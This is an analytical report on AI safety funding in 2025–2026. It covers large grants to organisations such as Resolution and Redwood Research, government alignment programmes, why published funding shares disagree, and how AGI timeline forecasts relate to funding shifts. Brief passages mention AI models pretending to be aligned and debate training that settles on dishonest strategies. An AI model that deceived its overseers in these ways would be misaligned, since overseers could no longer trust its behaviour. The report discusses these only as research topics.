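| Resolution | $108 million, plus $52 million conditional | Not stated | Theory and experiments |
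| Redwood Research | Over $70 million | 2 years | Empirical |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | 3 years | Data and forecasts about AI |
| Mathematical AI Safety Institute | $10 million | Initial grant | Mathematics and field-building |

Redwood, best known for research on AI control and on models that pretend to be aligned, has a grant of at least $35 million a year. It received $10.7 million in 2022.

Epoch AI's grant is more than double the total Coefficient gave it over the previous four years. Under McAleese's rule, which counts forecasting as non-technical, the grant is governance money. Muehlhauser helped recommend it, so it may have come from the governance budget and fall outside the $1 billion.

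Coefficient says that staff time is the main limit on what it can do, which gives it a practical reason to make large grants. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI grantmaking teams, so each would have to handle about $23 million to reach $1 billion in a year. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes a similar limit across the whole field, where dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over several years, but only a tiny number of advisers can find and check the projects.

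A shortage like this favours organisations over individuals, because a $20 million grant doesn't take a hundred times as long to assess as a $200,000 one. In September 2026, Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders of new AI safety organisations anything from $200,000 to more than $200 million. That month it also handed over its career grants for individuals to BlueDot.

### Resolution's plan

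Resolution launched in 2026 as Sequent. It changed its name two weeks later because a formal verification start-up was already called Sequent, according to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*.

Geoffrey Irving, who leads the research, was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and before that worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. The other founders come from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, which was the largest of the small theory groups in 2025. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that Timaeus started in 2023 with $143,000 and has since merged with Resolution.

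Coefficient is Resolution's only funder so far. The conditional $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs. The funding took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The money will pay for researchers, the use of AI models, and chips to run small and medium-sized experiments. A small part is for grants to other groups.

Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution wants good reasons to expect that the system will be aligned. Developers can test a model's behaviour in situations they control, but not in every long task it will later do in the world, and good behaviour in tests may not carry over to those tasks.

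One kind of reason is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method's chance of producing unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level if training time, data and similar quantities are large enough. Theorists have such proofs for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't aim to prove one for them. Its researchers will assume that training has certain properties, prove a guarantee from those assumptions, and use experiments to bring real training as close to the assumptions as they can.

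Debate between AI systems, which Google DeepMind also studies, shows why the assumptions matter. A theorist might prove that both debaters do best by being honest. But training by gradient descent can settle on a dishonest strategy that no small change would improve. The theorem would then be true but useless for showing that the trained debaters are honest. To rule this out, researchers need a theory of which strategies training reaches, which is close to what Timaeus studies. Resolution's founders give this as an example of why the two groups should work together.

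The plan also depends on using AI for much of the research. The founders point out that AI agents have become much better at running experiments since late 2025. AI has also begun to produce new mathematics, including a disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Much of the early work will be fairly ordinary, such as writing instructions for coding agents and having a model from another family check a result.

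Resolution expects theory to make this automation more reliable, because researchers can check an idea with both a proof and an experiment. Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 plausible but false results, and each kind of check catches 90% of them. One check leaves 100 false results, and two leave 10 if they fail independently. But if the proof and the experiment rely on the same bad definition, a false result can pass both.

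The founders aren't confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are honest. Current models are worse than the best human researchers at choosing which theorems to prove and which definitions to use, and these mistakes are hard to catch. This seems to me the most serious weakness in the plan, because faster proofs don't help anyone judge whether the mathematics describes a real AI system.

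Agent foundations has a small place in Resolution's plans. Resolution lists five research areas: oversight, learning theory, explanations of what models know, game theory, and the "personas" that models adopt. Agent foundations is one of three examples under game theory. Resolution will begin with only some of the areas, depending on which research directors it can hire. It also hopes to apply ideas from agent foundations to today's language models sooner than the people who developed those ideas had planned.

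Resolution aims to have 40–80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years. This won't all be growth for the field, since the staff of Timaeus already worked on theory. Resolution plans to hire experienced researchers rather than train people who still need a lot of mentoring. Its founders acknowledge that this could reduce opportunities for newcomers and make it harder for other new organisations to find leaders.

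### An institute for mathematicians

Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute 12 days after its first conversation about the project. The institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with people who build advanced models. Jacob Tsimerman will be its scientific director, according to *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026). Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and then took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

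The institute aims to develop precise methods for measuring the risks of AI. Its work will be mathematical, but it may have little in common with the theory of idealised agents, because the visitors will learn the subject from people who train real systems. The institute is also partly a field-building effort. The grant will have paid for one semester of work from each professor who returns to their old research, but a few who stay in the field could noticeably enlarge the small group now doing alignment theory.

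### Public money

Governments have also begun to pay for theory. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million, and new partners later raised the total to £27 million. Its backers also include charities and companies such as OpenAI.

According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one application in 13. The average grant would be £450,000 if all £27 million had gone to these projects, but it is probably lower because the institute planned a second round.

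The projects come from fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. UK AISI has described three of them:

- Economists including Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT will study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. One of their questions is what a designer gains by making an AI system forget things, which isn't an option with people.
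- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will test a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. With the usual methods, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a network will settle on.
- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Its designers want the checking part to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception.

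The economics project is clearly conceptual. The Stanford project starts from theory and tests it on real training, and LawZero's project mainly concerns design. If the other 57 projects are similar, the Alignment Project supports a good deal of theory, but most of that theory is about trained systems or the rules for them.

Several people who ran the Alignment Project, including Irving, have left for Resolution. Two of the largest sources of money for alignment theory therefore depend on the judgement of some of the same people.

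Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has an even larger programme, Safeguarded AI, with an original budget of £59 million. The programme aimed to have AI systems produce mathematical proofs that their actions meet a safety specification. It covers engineering as well as mathematics, and the agency has since changed it, so the original budget is a poor guide to how much the agency will spend on theory.

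The US research agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation have started AI Forge, which funds university research through one-year awards of about $1.5 million each. It covers interpretability, control, robustness and assurance, so most of the money will probably go to experiments.

### Other new funders

Other funders have grown quickly, but they publish too little for their grants to be divided by kind of work. Manifund estimates that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025, and reports that Longview aimed for $200 million in 2026. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave roughly $15 million in 2025. In Germany, the investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund whose focus areas include cybersecurity, international agreements and loss of control over AI.

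The chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Computing power mostly helps people who run experiments, though it could also help theorists if they start to rely on AI models as heavily as Resolution plans to.

### Did theory gain?

Theory funding clearly grew in dollars. Tsimerman's institute alone received more than six times what the Alignment Research Center received in 2022. If only a tenth of Resolution's guaranteed money goes to theory, that adds another $10.8 million.

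Theory's share of Coefficient's money probably didn't rise in 2025, when the one theory grant with public terms made up 1% of technical giving, but it very likely rose in 2026. The grant to the Alignment Research Center was about 2.5% of Open Philanthropy's 2022 AI grants outside governance. The same share of $1 billion would be $25 million, and the money for Tsimerman's institute plus 14% of Resolution's guaranteed money would reach that amount. Resolution differs from other large safety organisations mainly in its theory work, so it will almost certainly spend more than 14% of that money on theory, although the exact share depends on how its experiments are classified.

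Most of this increase comes from a single grant. If Coefficient makes no similar grant in 2027, theory's share of new commitments will fall sharply, even while Resolution is still hiring.

The new theory also differs from the work of MIRI's agent foundations team on idealised agents. Most of the new money funds theories of how neural networks learn, or of training methods that developers could use. Researchers can already compare parts of these theories with real models. Many of the researchers come from university departments of mathematics, economics and computer science, and have no connection to the rationality community that Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024.

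Agent foundations itself has gained much less. Resolution's guaranteed money is more than 50 times the $1.9 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for agent foundations in 2026. Researchers in that field could seek funding from Resolution, but they would have a better chance if they could show how their ideas apply to language models.

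## Why do estimates of the shares disagree?

Published totals for the same funder in the same year can differ by a factor of six. Most are correct, but they cover different kinds of work, different months or different donors. Depending on the source, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving either rose by a quarter or fell by two fifths between 2023 and 2024. Shares are even less reliable than totals, because a single large grant often fits two categories.

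### Three totals for Open Philanthropy in 2024

Three estimates put Open Philanthropy's 2024 giving to AI safety at $28 million, about $50 million and $168 million. None of these totals includes policy grants.

| Total | What it covers | Evaluations and benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| $28 million | Technical grants on the website by late October | $19 million (68%) |
| About $50 million | Technical research projects, whole year | About $25 million (50%) |
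| $168 million | Technical research, security and field-building, whole year | At least $25 million (15%) |

The $28 million comes from a count made in October 2024, so it doesn't cover the whole year. It also leaves out some money that a later count would miss too, because Open Philanthropy generally excludes from the database grants it recommends to donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, across all causes.

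The $50 million is Open Philanthropy's own figure, though a later letter from its chief executive gave $46 million. Coefficient Giving published the $168 million figure in 2026. That figure also includes security and field-building, which make up more than two thirds of the total.

The evaluations share falls from 68% in the October count to 50% in the full-year figure, partly because the October count covered an unrepresentative set of grants. The full-year total is about $22 million higher, but evaluations account for only about $6 million of the difference. This comparison is rough, since the October count included some forecasting and field-building that the full-year figure may leave out. Still, anyone who used the database that autumn would have underestimated the amount of other technical research.

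### Did SFF's giving rise or fall in 2024?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes a total for each grant round and a separate annual total on its homepage, and the two series move in opposite directions.

| Source | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the announced rounds | $42.3 million | $24.0 million | −43% |
| SFF's homepage | $33 million | $41 million | +24% |

The first row is the sum of the rounds listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The 2023 rounds include $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants because Jaan Tallinn asked SFF to include it (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Without Lightspeed, they total $32.7 million, which matches the figure on the homepage.

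The 2024 round totals exclude $16.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's separate committee, which takes no applications and lists its grants on the fund's *Initiative Committee* page. Adding this amount gives $40.6 million, which again matches the homepage.

The homepage is the better source for what SFF itself organised. But the total that reached grantees through all these channels includes both Lightspeed and the committee, and it fell only 4%, from $42.3 million to $40.6 million.

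Estimates can disagree even about a single funding round, because a round can have two totals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) gives $19.01 million as the amount recommended and $19.86 million as the amount SFF expected to distribute. The totals differ because SFF had paid some grants in advance, before its evaluators settled on a smaller sum. More than half of the difference went to the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University. The evaluators recommended $32,000 for the lab, which had already been awarded $480,000, so an estimate based on recommended amounts would count 93% less for this grant.

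### Uninformative labels

Sorting grants by title works badly for theory. In SFF's list for the second half of 2023, only one title mentions agent foundations, a $100,400 grant called "Jha Agent Foundations Research". A reader who knows the field would add $266,000 for "Payor Alignment Research" and $713,000 for Orthogonal, which received part of its money from Lightspeed and part from SFF in advance. The subject's share of the round then rises from 0.5% to 5%. (James Payor's later SFF grant was for agent foundations, but the work in 2023 may have been different.)

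The $0.1 million given earlier for SFF's agent foundations grants in 2023 left out Lightspeed. With Lightspeed included, the grants came to about $1.1 million in 2023, $0.1 million in 2024 and $1.7 million in 2025, so the increase in 2025 looks partly like a recovery from one bad year.

Sorting grants by the charity that receives them causes other mistakes. The same 2023 list includes a $341,000 grant payable to MIRI, but MIRI was only handling the money for AI Impacts, which works on forecasting.

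General support grants are hard to classify even with careful reading. SFF gave nearly every grant in its 2024 main round as general support, so the stated purposes don't show how to divide the money. The Topos Institute, which does mathematical research, received $613,000 from SFF's round and committee that year, with $300,000 for developing software called CatColab and $313,000 for general support. The amount spent on theory could be anywhere from nothing to $313,000, or more if the software counts as theory.

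### Money in the wrong year, counted twice or missing

Multi-year grants distort comparisons between categories as well as between years. In 2026, Coefficient granted Redwood Research over $70 million for two years and Epoch AI $68 million for three, so Redwood can spend about $35 million a year and Epoch about $23 million. If Redwood is counted as empirical and Epoch as governance, empirical work gets 51% of the total committed in these two grants but 61% of the annual spending.

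Regranting makes it easy to count money twice. In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund gave out $6.67 million. That year it received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy, and SFF and Lightspeed recommended a total of $762,000 for it. Adding up all the funders' totals would count as much as $3.9 million twice, or 58% of what the fund gave out. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese avoids most of this by leaving grants to the fund out of Open Philanthropy's total. An analyst who doesn't do this may also classify the same dollars as field-building when the fund receives them and as research when it grants them.

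Recipients' announcements can also lead to double counting. The $30 million in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* includes money from Coefficient, SFF and the AI Safety Fund that also appears in those funders' totals. OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project went into an existing government fund, so it should be counted in either the total for companies or the fund's total, but not both.

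Unpublished grants are harder to correct for, because outsiders don't know how many there are. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) thought that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. The post first concluded that grantmaking connected with effective altruism had declined steadily since 2022, but withdrew some of its observations after readers supplied more data, which suggested that total funding was not declining. Part of the problem was having to estimate a full year's giving from half a year of records.

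The missing grants can also fund a different mix of work from the published ones. Manifund could not find several grants in Coefficient's database, including those to Resolution and Jacob Tsimerman's institute, so anyone who classified the grants in that database would have missed most of the known money for theory in 2026.

### Work without a grant

Grant databases leave out what AI developers pay their own safety staff. McAleese estimated that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, together spent $32 million a year on their safety teams, with a range of $19–54 million. He multiplied the size of each team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover other expenses. The estimate is now far out of date, but it shows how much the omission can change a share. Open Philanthropy gave the Alignment Research Center about 2.1% of its 2022 AI budget, and adding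 the $32 million to that budget lowers the share to 1.4%.

Estimating the companies' spending as twice their salaries probably understates the cost of experiments. McAleese calculated from tax returns that MIRI's total expenses were 1.6 times its wages, while Redwood's were 3.3 times. Using Redwood's ratio for the companies would raise the $32 million estimate to about $53 million.

Universities are even harder to include. McAleese's estimates of their contribution run from $220,000 to $64 million a year. The low end covers only academics connected with effective altruism, and the high end includes other researchers too.

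Funding figures omit unpaid work and forum posts altogether, and counts of papers often omit them too. A compilation of events and papers published in July 2026 found almost no preprints on agent foundations before 2024, although MIRI had worked on the subject since 2013. Its author attributes this to the search, because "agent foundations" is a newer term than the research it describes. A database would also record some money later than the work it paid for, such as the Corrigibility Research Fund's $75,000 in prizes for completed research.

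### How far one label can move a share

The largest uncertainty for 2026 is how to classify Resolution. If Coefficient commits $1 billion in 2026, the guaranteed part of the grant described in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* is 11% of that total, and the whole grant is 16%. Calling Resolution conceptual instead of empirical would therefore add 11 to 16 percentage points to the conceptual share, and splitting its money equally between theory and experiments would add 5 to 8. Tsimerman's institute adds only one point.

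Four of the seven founders whom Resolution names come from Timaeus, which McAleese's 2025 list puts under interpretability. An analyst could reasonably keep that label for 2025 and call Resolution conceptual in 2026. Those four researchers would then move from one category to the other without changing their work, and part of the apparent growth in conceptual work would come from relabelling.

How evaluations are classified affects the split between technical and governance work just as much. The table below shows governance's share of combined technical and governance grants. It uses Open Philanthropy's 2023 governance total of $18.4 million because the 2024 total isn't available.

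| Technical total for 2024 | Evaluations counted as empirical | Evaluations counted as governance |
|---|---|---|
| $28 million | 40% | 81% |
| About $50 million | 27% | 63% |

Counting evaluations as governance raises the governance share by roughly 40 percentage points, whichever total is right. It also raises theory's share of the remaining money. A $1 million theory grant is 2% of $50 million, but 4% of the $25 million left after evaluations are moved.

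More data wouldn't settle which label is right, because the answer depends on whether an analyst classifies work by method or by purpose.

### The July 2026 compilation

The July 2026 compilation is the broadest attempt so far to put money, organisations and publications in one place. It covers 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, each with a year, an organisation, a kind of work, a source and the author's confidence in it. It keeps four views of money apart so that nobody adds the same dollars twice:

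- Itemised grants, which total $763.6 million.
- Funders' annual totals, such as $304.5 million for Open Philanthropy.
- Venture capital of $268.5 million in five safety start-ups, whose investors expect a return.
- Pledges, organisations' budgets and estimates for the whole field, which the author never adds up because they overlap.

The separation helps prevent misleading totals. Open Philanthropy appears as $176.8 million in itemised grants and $304.5 million in annual totals, and adding the two would be wrong. The FTX Future Fund had pledged about $160 million, but the compilation traces only $18.7 million of its grants by name. Venture capital can also far exceed the grants in a small category. Interpretability received $1.04 million in itemised grants, about 0.15% of the money that the author sorted by kind of work. Adding the $50 million that investors put into Goodfire, an interpretability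 company, would raise interpretability's share to 7%.

However, the compilation is only partly itemised. It has only 79 entries for grants, while SFF made 88 grants in 2025 alone. SFF's $144 million comes from adding up whole rounds. The government entries include entire programme budgets, such as £100 million for the UK's AI taskforce and £59 million for Safeguarded AI, which aren't payments to particular researchers.

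The shares depend heavily on how these budgets are labelled. The compilation puts the UK taskforce under field-building, its largest category at $326.1 million, or 48% of the sorted money. It puts the Canadian and Australian safety institutes under evaluations, which have $96.7 million, or 14%. If the UK taskforce's £100 million (about $125 million) went under evaluations too, evaluations would become the largest category, with 33% compared with 30% for field-building.

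Some categories are also missing large grants. Open Philanthropy gave EleutherAI $2.6 million for interpretability research in November 2023, more than twice what the compilation records for interpretability from all funders in all years. One of the compilation's main findings is that interpretability gets 37 times as many papers as its funding would predict. Including the EleutherAI grant alone would cut that to about 11 times. The compilation lists $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy for evaluations, but Open Philanthropy spent about $25 million on benchmarks in 2024.

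The author also concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. This is doubtful, because the government figure includes budgets for several years and the author compares it with an incomplete list of private grants. For 2024 to mid-2026, the compilation lists about $335 million in grants from all funders, while Coefficient alone committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025. Coefficient published those figures two months after the compilation came out, so the author couldn't have used them.

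### What do the event counts measure?

The compilation's best-known result for theory is based on events other than grants, such as founding an organisation or publishing an important paper. The share of these events classed as "Foundations and strategy" fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while the share classed as technical safety rose to about 60%.

The percentages represent very few events. The earlier period has nine events, so 67% is six, and reclassifying one would change the share by 11 points. The later period has 82, so 6% is about five. The recorded rate of foundations and strategy events tripled, from six in nine years to about five in two and a half years, while their share fell from 67% to 6%.

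The category is also broader than conceptual research, because it combines agent foundations and value learning with forecasting and "macrostrategy", meaning broad research on humanity's long-term risks. Several early events are the foundings of institutes such as the Future of Humanity Institute. The only recent event for agent foundations is MIRI's change of mission in 2024, so even people leaving a subject can count as an event.

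The event counts measure how much their author collected, not how much happened. The author relied mainly on later histories of the field for the early years, but searched recent years in much more detail. Many of the recent research events come from Arb Research's review of technical safety, and many of the governance events come from government documents. Forum posts about theory were less likely to be included. Each event also counts once, whatever its size, so a summit of 27 countries counts the same as the founding of a two-person organisation.

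The foundations share probably did decline, since headcounts also suggest that conceptual research grew more slowly than the rest of the field, but the drop from 67% to 6% does not measure the size of the decline.

The author is also more cautious about paper counts. The single search term "interpretability" matched so many ordinary machine learning papers that removing it cut the count severalfold. The compilation's combined search, which counts each paper once, finds 351 safety papers in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025. The author considers this total more reliable than the sum of the separate searches, which can count one paper under several subjects.

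### A rule for comparable shares

Three changes in how funders and analysts report grants would remove much of the disagreement.

Each grant should have as many labels as it needs, with separate labels for method and purpose. A benchmark for cyberattacks would be empirical by method and governance by purpose. Readers could then use whichever definition suits their question without sorting the grants again.

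Analysts should also give every share a low and a high bound. The low bound counts only grants that belong entirely to a category, and the high bound adds the full amount of every grant that belongs partly to it. The range for SFF's AI grants, which is based on *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), already uses these bounds.

Estimates should count money in the years when grantees can spend it, and under the organisation that finally spends it. Otherwise, a three-year grant can look like a sharp rise in funding followed by a sharp fall, and regranted money can be counted twice.

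The table below applies the rule, by method and field, to the four AI grants Coefficient has described for 2026. It assumes that Resolution spends its guaranteed $108 million over three years and that Tsimerman's institute spends its $10 million in one year. Resolution counts as conceptual and empirical, and the institute as conceptual and field-building. Epoch AI counts as governance and empirical because its grant pays for more benchmarking as well as data and economics. Redwood counts only as empirical. Together, the four grantees can spend about $104 million a year.

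| Kind of work | Low bound | High bound |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 0% | 44% |
| Empirical | 34% | 90% |
| Governance | 0% | 22% |
| Field-building | 0% | 10% |

These ranges are too wide to be much use on their own, but they show where more information would help. If Resolution reported that between 30% and 70% of its spending went to theory, the conceptual range would narrow to 10–34%. More detail about Redwood would not narrow it. The ranges are narrower when the money is split among many smaller grants. In SFF's 2025 round, for example, the conceptual share was between 6% and 14%, depending on how mixed organisations were counted.

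Spreading a grant evenly over its term overstates early spending by an organisation that is still hiring, as Resolution is. Funders could ask applicants to estimate how they will divide their time, which would take only a few minutes, but applicants may describe their work in the way they think the funder prefers. Year-end estimates based on the grantee's actual budget would be more reliable. The bounds for older general support grants will probably stay wide, because few grantees kept records that separate theory from experiments.

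## Did shorter timelines cause the shift?

Shorter timelines explain part of the shift away from conceptual research, most clearly at MIRI, but they explain funders' behaviour less well. Open Philanthropy's technical grants shrank in 2023 and 2024, while most forecasters were shortening their timelines. Its commitments then doubled in 2025, while many of the same forecasters were lengthening theirs. The effect of timelines is also hard to isolate, because people came to believe transformative AI was closer after seeing better language models, and those models also gave experimenters more to study.

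### Timeline estimates from 2020 to 2026

The table shows the year by which each source gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI. The researchers' dates come from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) and its successor, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The dates for Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of hundreds of people, come from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The past estimates of forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

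| Date of estimate | AI researchers | Metaculus | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | About 2070 | 2050, then 2030 | – |
| 2021 | – | – | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2059 | – | 2027 | 2050 |
| 2023 | 2047 | – | 2027 | – |
| Early 2024 | – | – | 2027 | 2038 |
| Early 2025 | – | 2031 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Early 2026 | – | 2033 | End of 2030 | 2035 |

The columns measure different things. Survey respondents estimated when machines will outperform people at every task, while the Metaculus question also requires some skill at robotics. Kokotajlo's date drops by 20 years within 2020 partly because the question changed. The first date is converted from a 40% chance by 2040, and the second is when Kokotajlo thought it might be too late to change the outcome.

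Survey answers also depend heavily on wording. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047 for machines that can do every task, but 2116 for the automation of every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that researchers who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to take part. The surveys are therefore better evidence of which way forecasts have moved than of when AI will reach these milestones.

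The people closest to AI safety shortened their timelines first. Kokotajlo's estimate had fallen to 2030 by November 2020, while the estimate from the survey of AI researchers barely changed between 2016 (2061) and 2022 (2059). The sharpest drop on Metaculus was for a weaker form of general AI, whose expected date went from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, according to The Decoder. That date had already reached 2028 by the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT can't have caused the whole drop. AI researchers in general shortened theirs in 2023, and AI Impacts summed up its 2024 round as "sooner than we thought" in the title of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

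Open Philanthropy's own staff were among the forecasters. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead it, gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 and a little over 10% by 2036. Ajeya Cotra, who managed the technical grants until 2024, wrote a well-known forecast in 2020 based on the computation such a system would need. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Tom Davidson revised her forecast in 2023 to allow for AI that speeds up its own development, which brought the expected date forward.

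The trend toward shorter timelines reversed for a while in 2025. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) compares people who had published at least two dated forecasts. Most moved to earlier dates in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 Metaculus, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved to later dates, and only Benjamin Todd moved to an earlier one. Everyone who revised their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The comparison is rough because it relies on guesses for some of the ranges and treats several definitions of AGI as equivalent.

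Kokotajlo's revisions in 2026 followed this pattern. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought its dates forward only slightly.

The largest change came in November. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Three months earlier, every forecast from their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. This revision came too late to influence any of the grants described so far.

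Some experts still expect AGI to take much longer. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median forecast for AGI in a 2026 panel was 2050. Since the panel's first round, about three quarters of participants had hardly changed their view of how much AI would matter. A funder who believed this panel would think there was plenty of time for a ten-year research programme.

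Recent events are evidence against the slower forecasts, at least on AI's abilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by then.

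### Do the dates match?

| Period | Most revised forecasts | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | Sooner | Open Philanthropy's AI grants peak, and MIRI begins to pull back from research |
| 2023–2024 | Sooner | Open Philanthropy's technical grants fall, Good Ventures drops some groups, and MIRI parts with its agent foundations team |
| 2025 | Later | Coefficient's technical safety commitments rise from $46 million to $157 million, and SFF's agent foundations grants rise from $0.1 million to $1.7 million |
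| 2026 | Sooner | Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion, including its largest grant for work with a strong theoretical side |

Technical grants did not grow in 2023 and 2024, although they should have if funders simply spent more on safety when they expected AI sooner. Theory had its best year in 2026, when it should have done badly if those expectations also led funders to cut it. SFF's increase in 2025 fits, since forecasters then expected AI a little later, which left theorists more time, but SFF's evaluators could have had many other reasons.

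If funders took time to act on changes in their views, the doubling in 2025 could be a late response to the forecasts of 2023 and 2024. But timelines had also shortened before 2023, so such a delay makes the subsequent fall in technical grants harder to explain. Open Philanthropy's shortage of grantmakers explains much of that fall, regardless of forecasts.

Lifland pushed his median back by about four years in 2025, after bringing it forward by almost thirty since 2021. A funder that noticed this delay could still have thought AI was much closer than it had believed when planning its earlier grants, so the mismatch in 2025 is only moderate evidence against shorter timelines as a cause. Open Philanthropy's staff may also have disagreed with the public forecasters, but nobody has published a year-by-year series of the staff's estimates.

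### What decision-makers say

MIRI gave the clearest timelines reason for cutting theory, since its leaders doubted that the agent foundations team would get significant results soon enough.

The clearest statement from a funder came in September 2026, when Coefficient Giving's head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking named shorter timelines as the first reason for giving more money and deciding faster. The grantmaker's own estimates had shortened because of rapid progress in AI, coding agents, the developers' revenue growth and daily use of the technology. In 2025, Coefficient had set up a team to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years.

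The same statement suggests that shorter timelines explain only part of the shift. It describes most of the work as worth doing even if transformative AI takes a long time to arrive, and Coefficient's other AI teams hedge across different timelines. The second reason it gives for growth is that a lot of new philanthropic money might soon arrive. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient wanted them ready to use the money well. That reason would hold even if transformative AI were 20 years away.

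Shorter timelines also changed how Coefficient finds projects. A grantmaker there wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that staff had moved towards spotting gaps in the field and recruiting people to fill them, and had closed an open call for proposals to make time for this. This gives more weight to what staff think is missing, so a theorist with an unusual idea, who could previously apply, may now have to wait for a grantmaker to decide that the field needs it.

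Other decision-makers gave reasons that had little to do with timelines. Good Ventures attributed its 2024 withdrawal to its leaders' limited attention, and Moskovitz added concerns about political influence and reputation. Open Philanthropy said its technical grantmaking was slow in 2024 because of hiring and disappointing results. Google DeepMind's Rohin Shah argued that a developer should do the research that needs its models or staff. Jaan Tallinn's priorities, as Manifund lists them, range from off-switches to AI that helps people think better, and most would be useful no matter when powerful AI arrived.

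Stated reasons are imperfect evidence because funders may leave out those that would embarrass them or offend their grantees. Telling a theorist "there isn't enough time for your research" is also kinder than saying "we don't think your research is good". Moskovitz's comments are unusually informative because he had little to gain from admitting that reputation played a part.

Staff at AI developers seem to expect faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff also expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. People with these expectations have a reason to prefer research that produces results quickly. But they also have models and compute that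 few outsiders have, so they would probably run experiments even if they expected slower progress.

### Other explanations

The growth of empirical research fits improvements in AI models better than it fits shorter timelines. In 2020 experimenters had few systems that could deceive anyone or pursue a complicated goal, but by 2024 they could test for both. Empirical research also kept growing in 2025, when forecasts moved later but models continued to improve. Better models also explain the rapid growth of safety papers at leading conferences, mostly by researchers with no known link to a safety organisation or funder. Many of them may never have considered when AGI would arrive, but they had interesting models to study and reviewers who wanted to read about them.

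ChatGPT made officials and voters pay attention to AI, and governments then set up institutes that hired many of the new governance staff. A government can respond to public worry this way whatever its officials think about AGI. But the attention ChatGPT brought can't explain the earlier growth, because recorded governance grants grew about sevenfold between 2020 and 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of that period.

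FTX's bankruptcy in November 2022 removed a large funder, and the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standards soon afterwards. Both changes hurt independent researchers, including theorists. But the FTX Future Fund had paid for many kinds of work, and nobody has shown that theory received an unusually large share. The bankruptcy is a good explanation for why money was scarce in 2023, but it explains little about how funders divided the much larger sums of 2025 and 2026.

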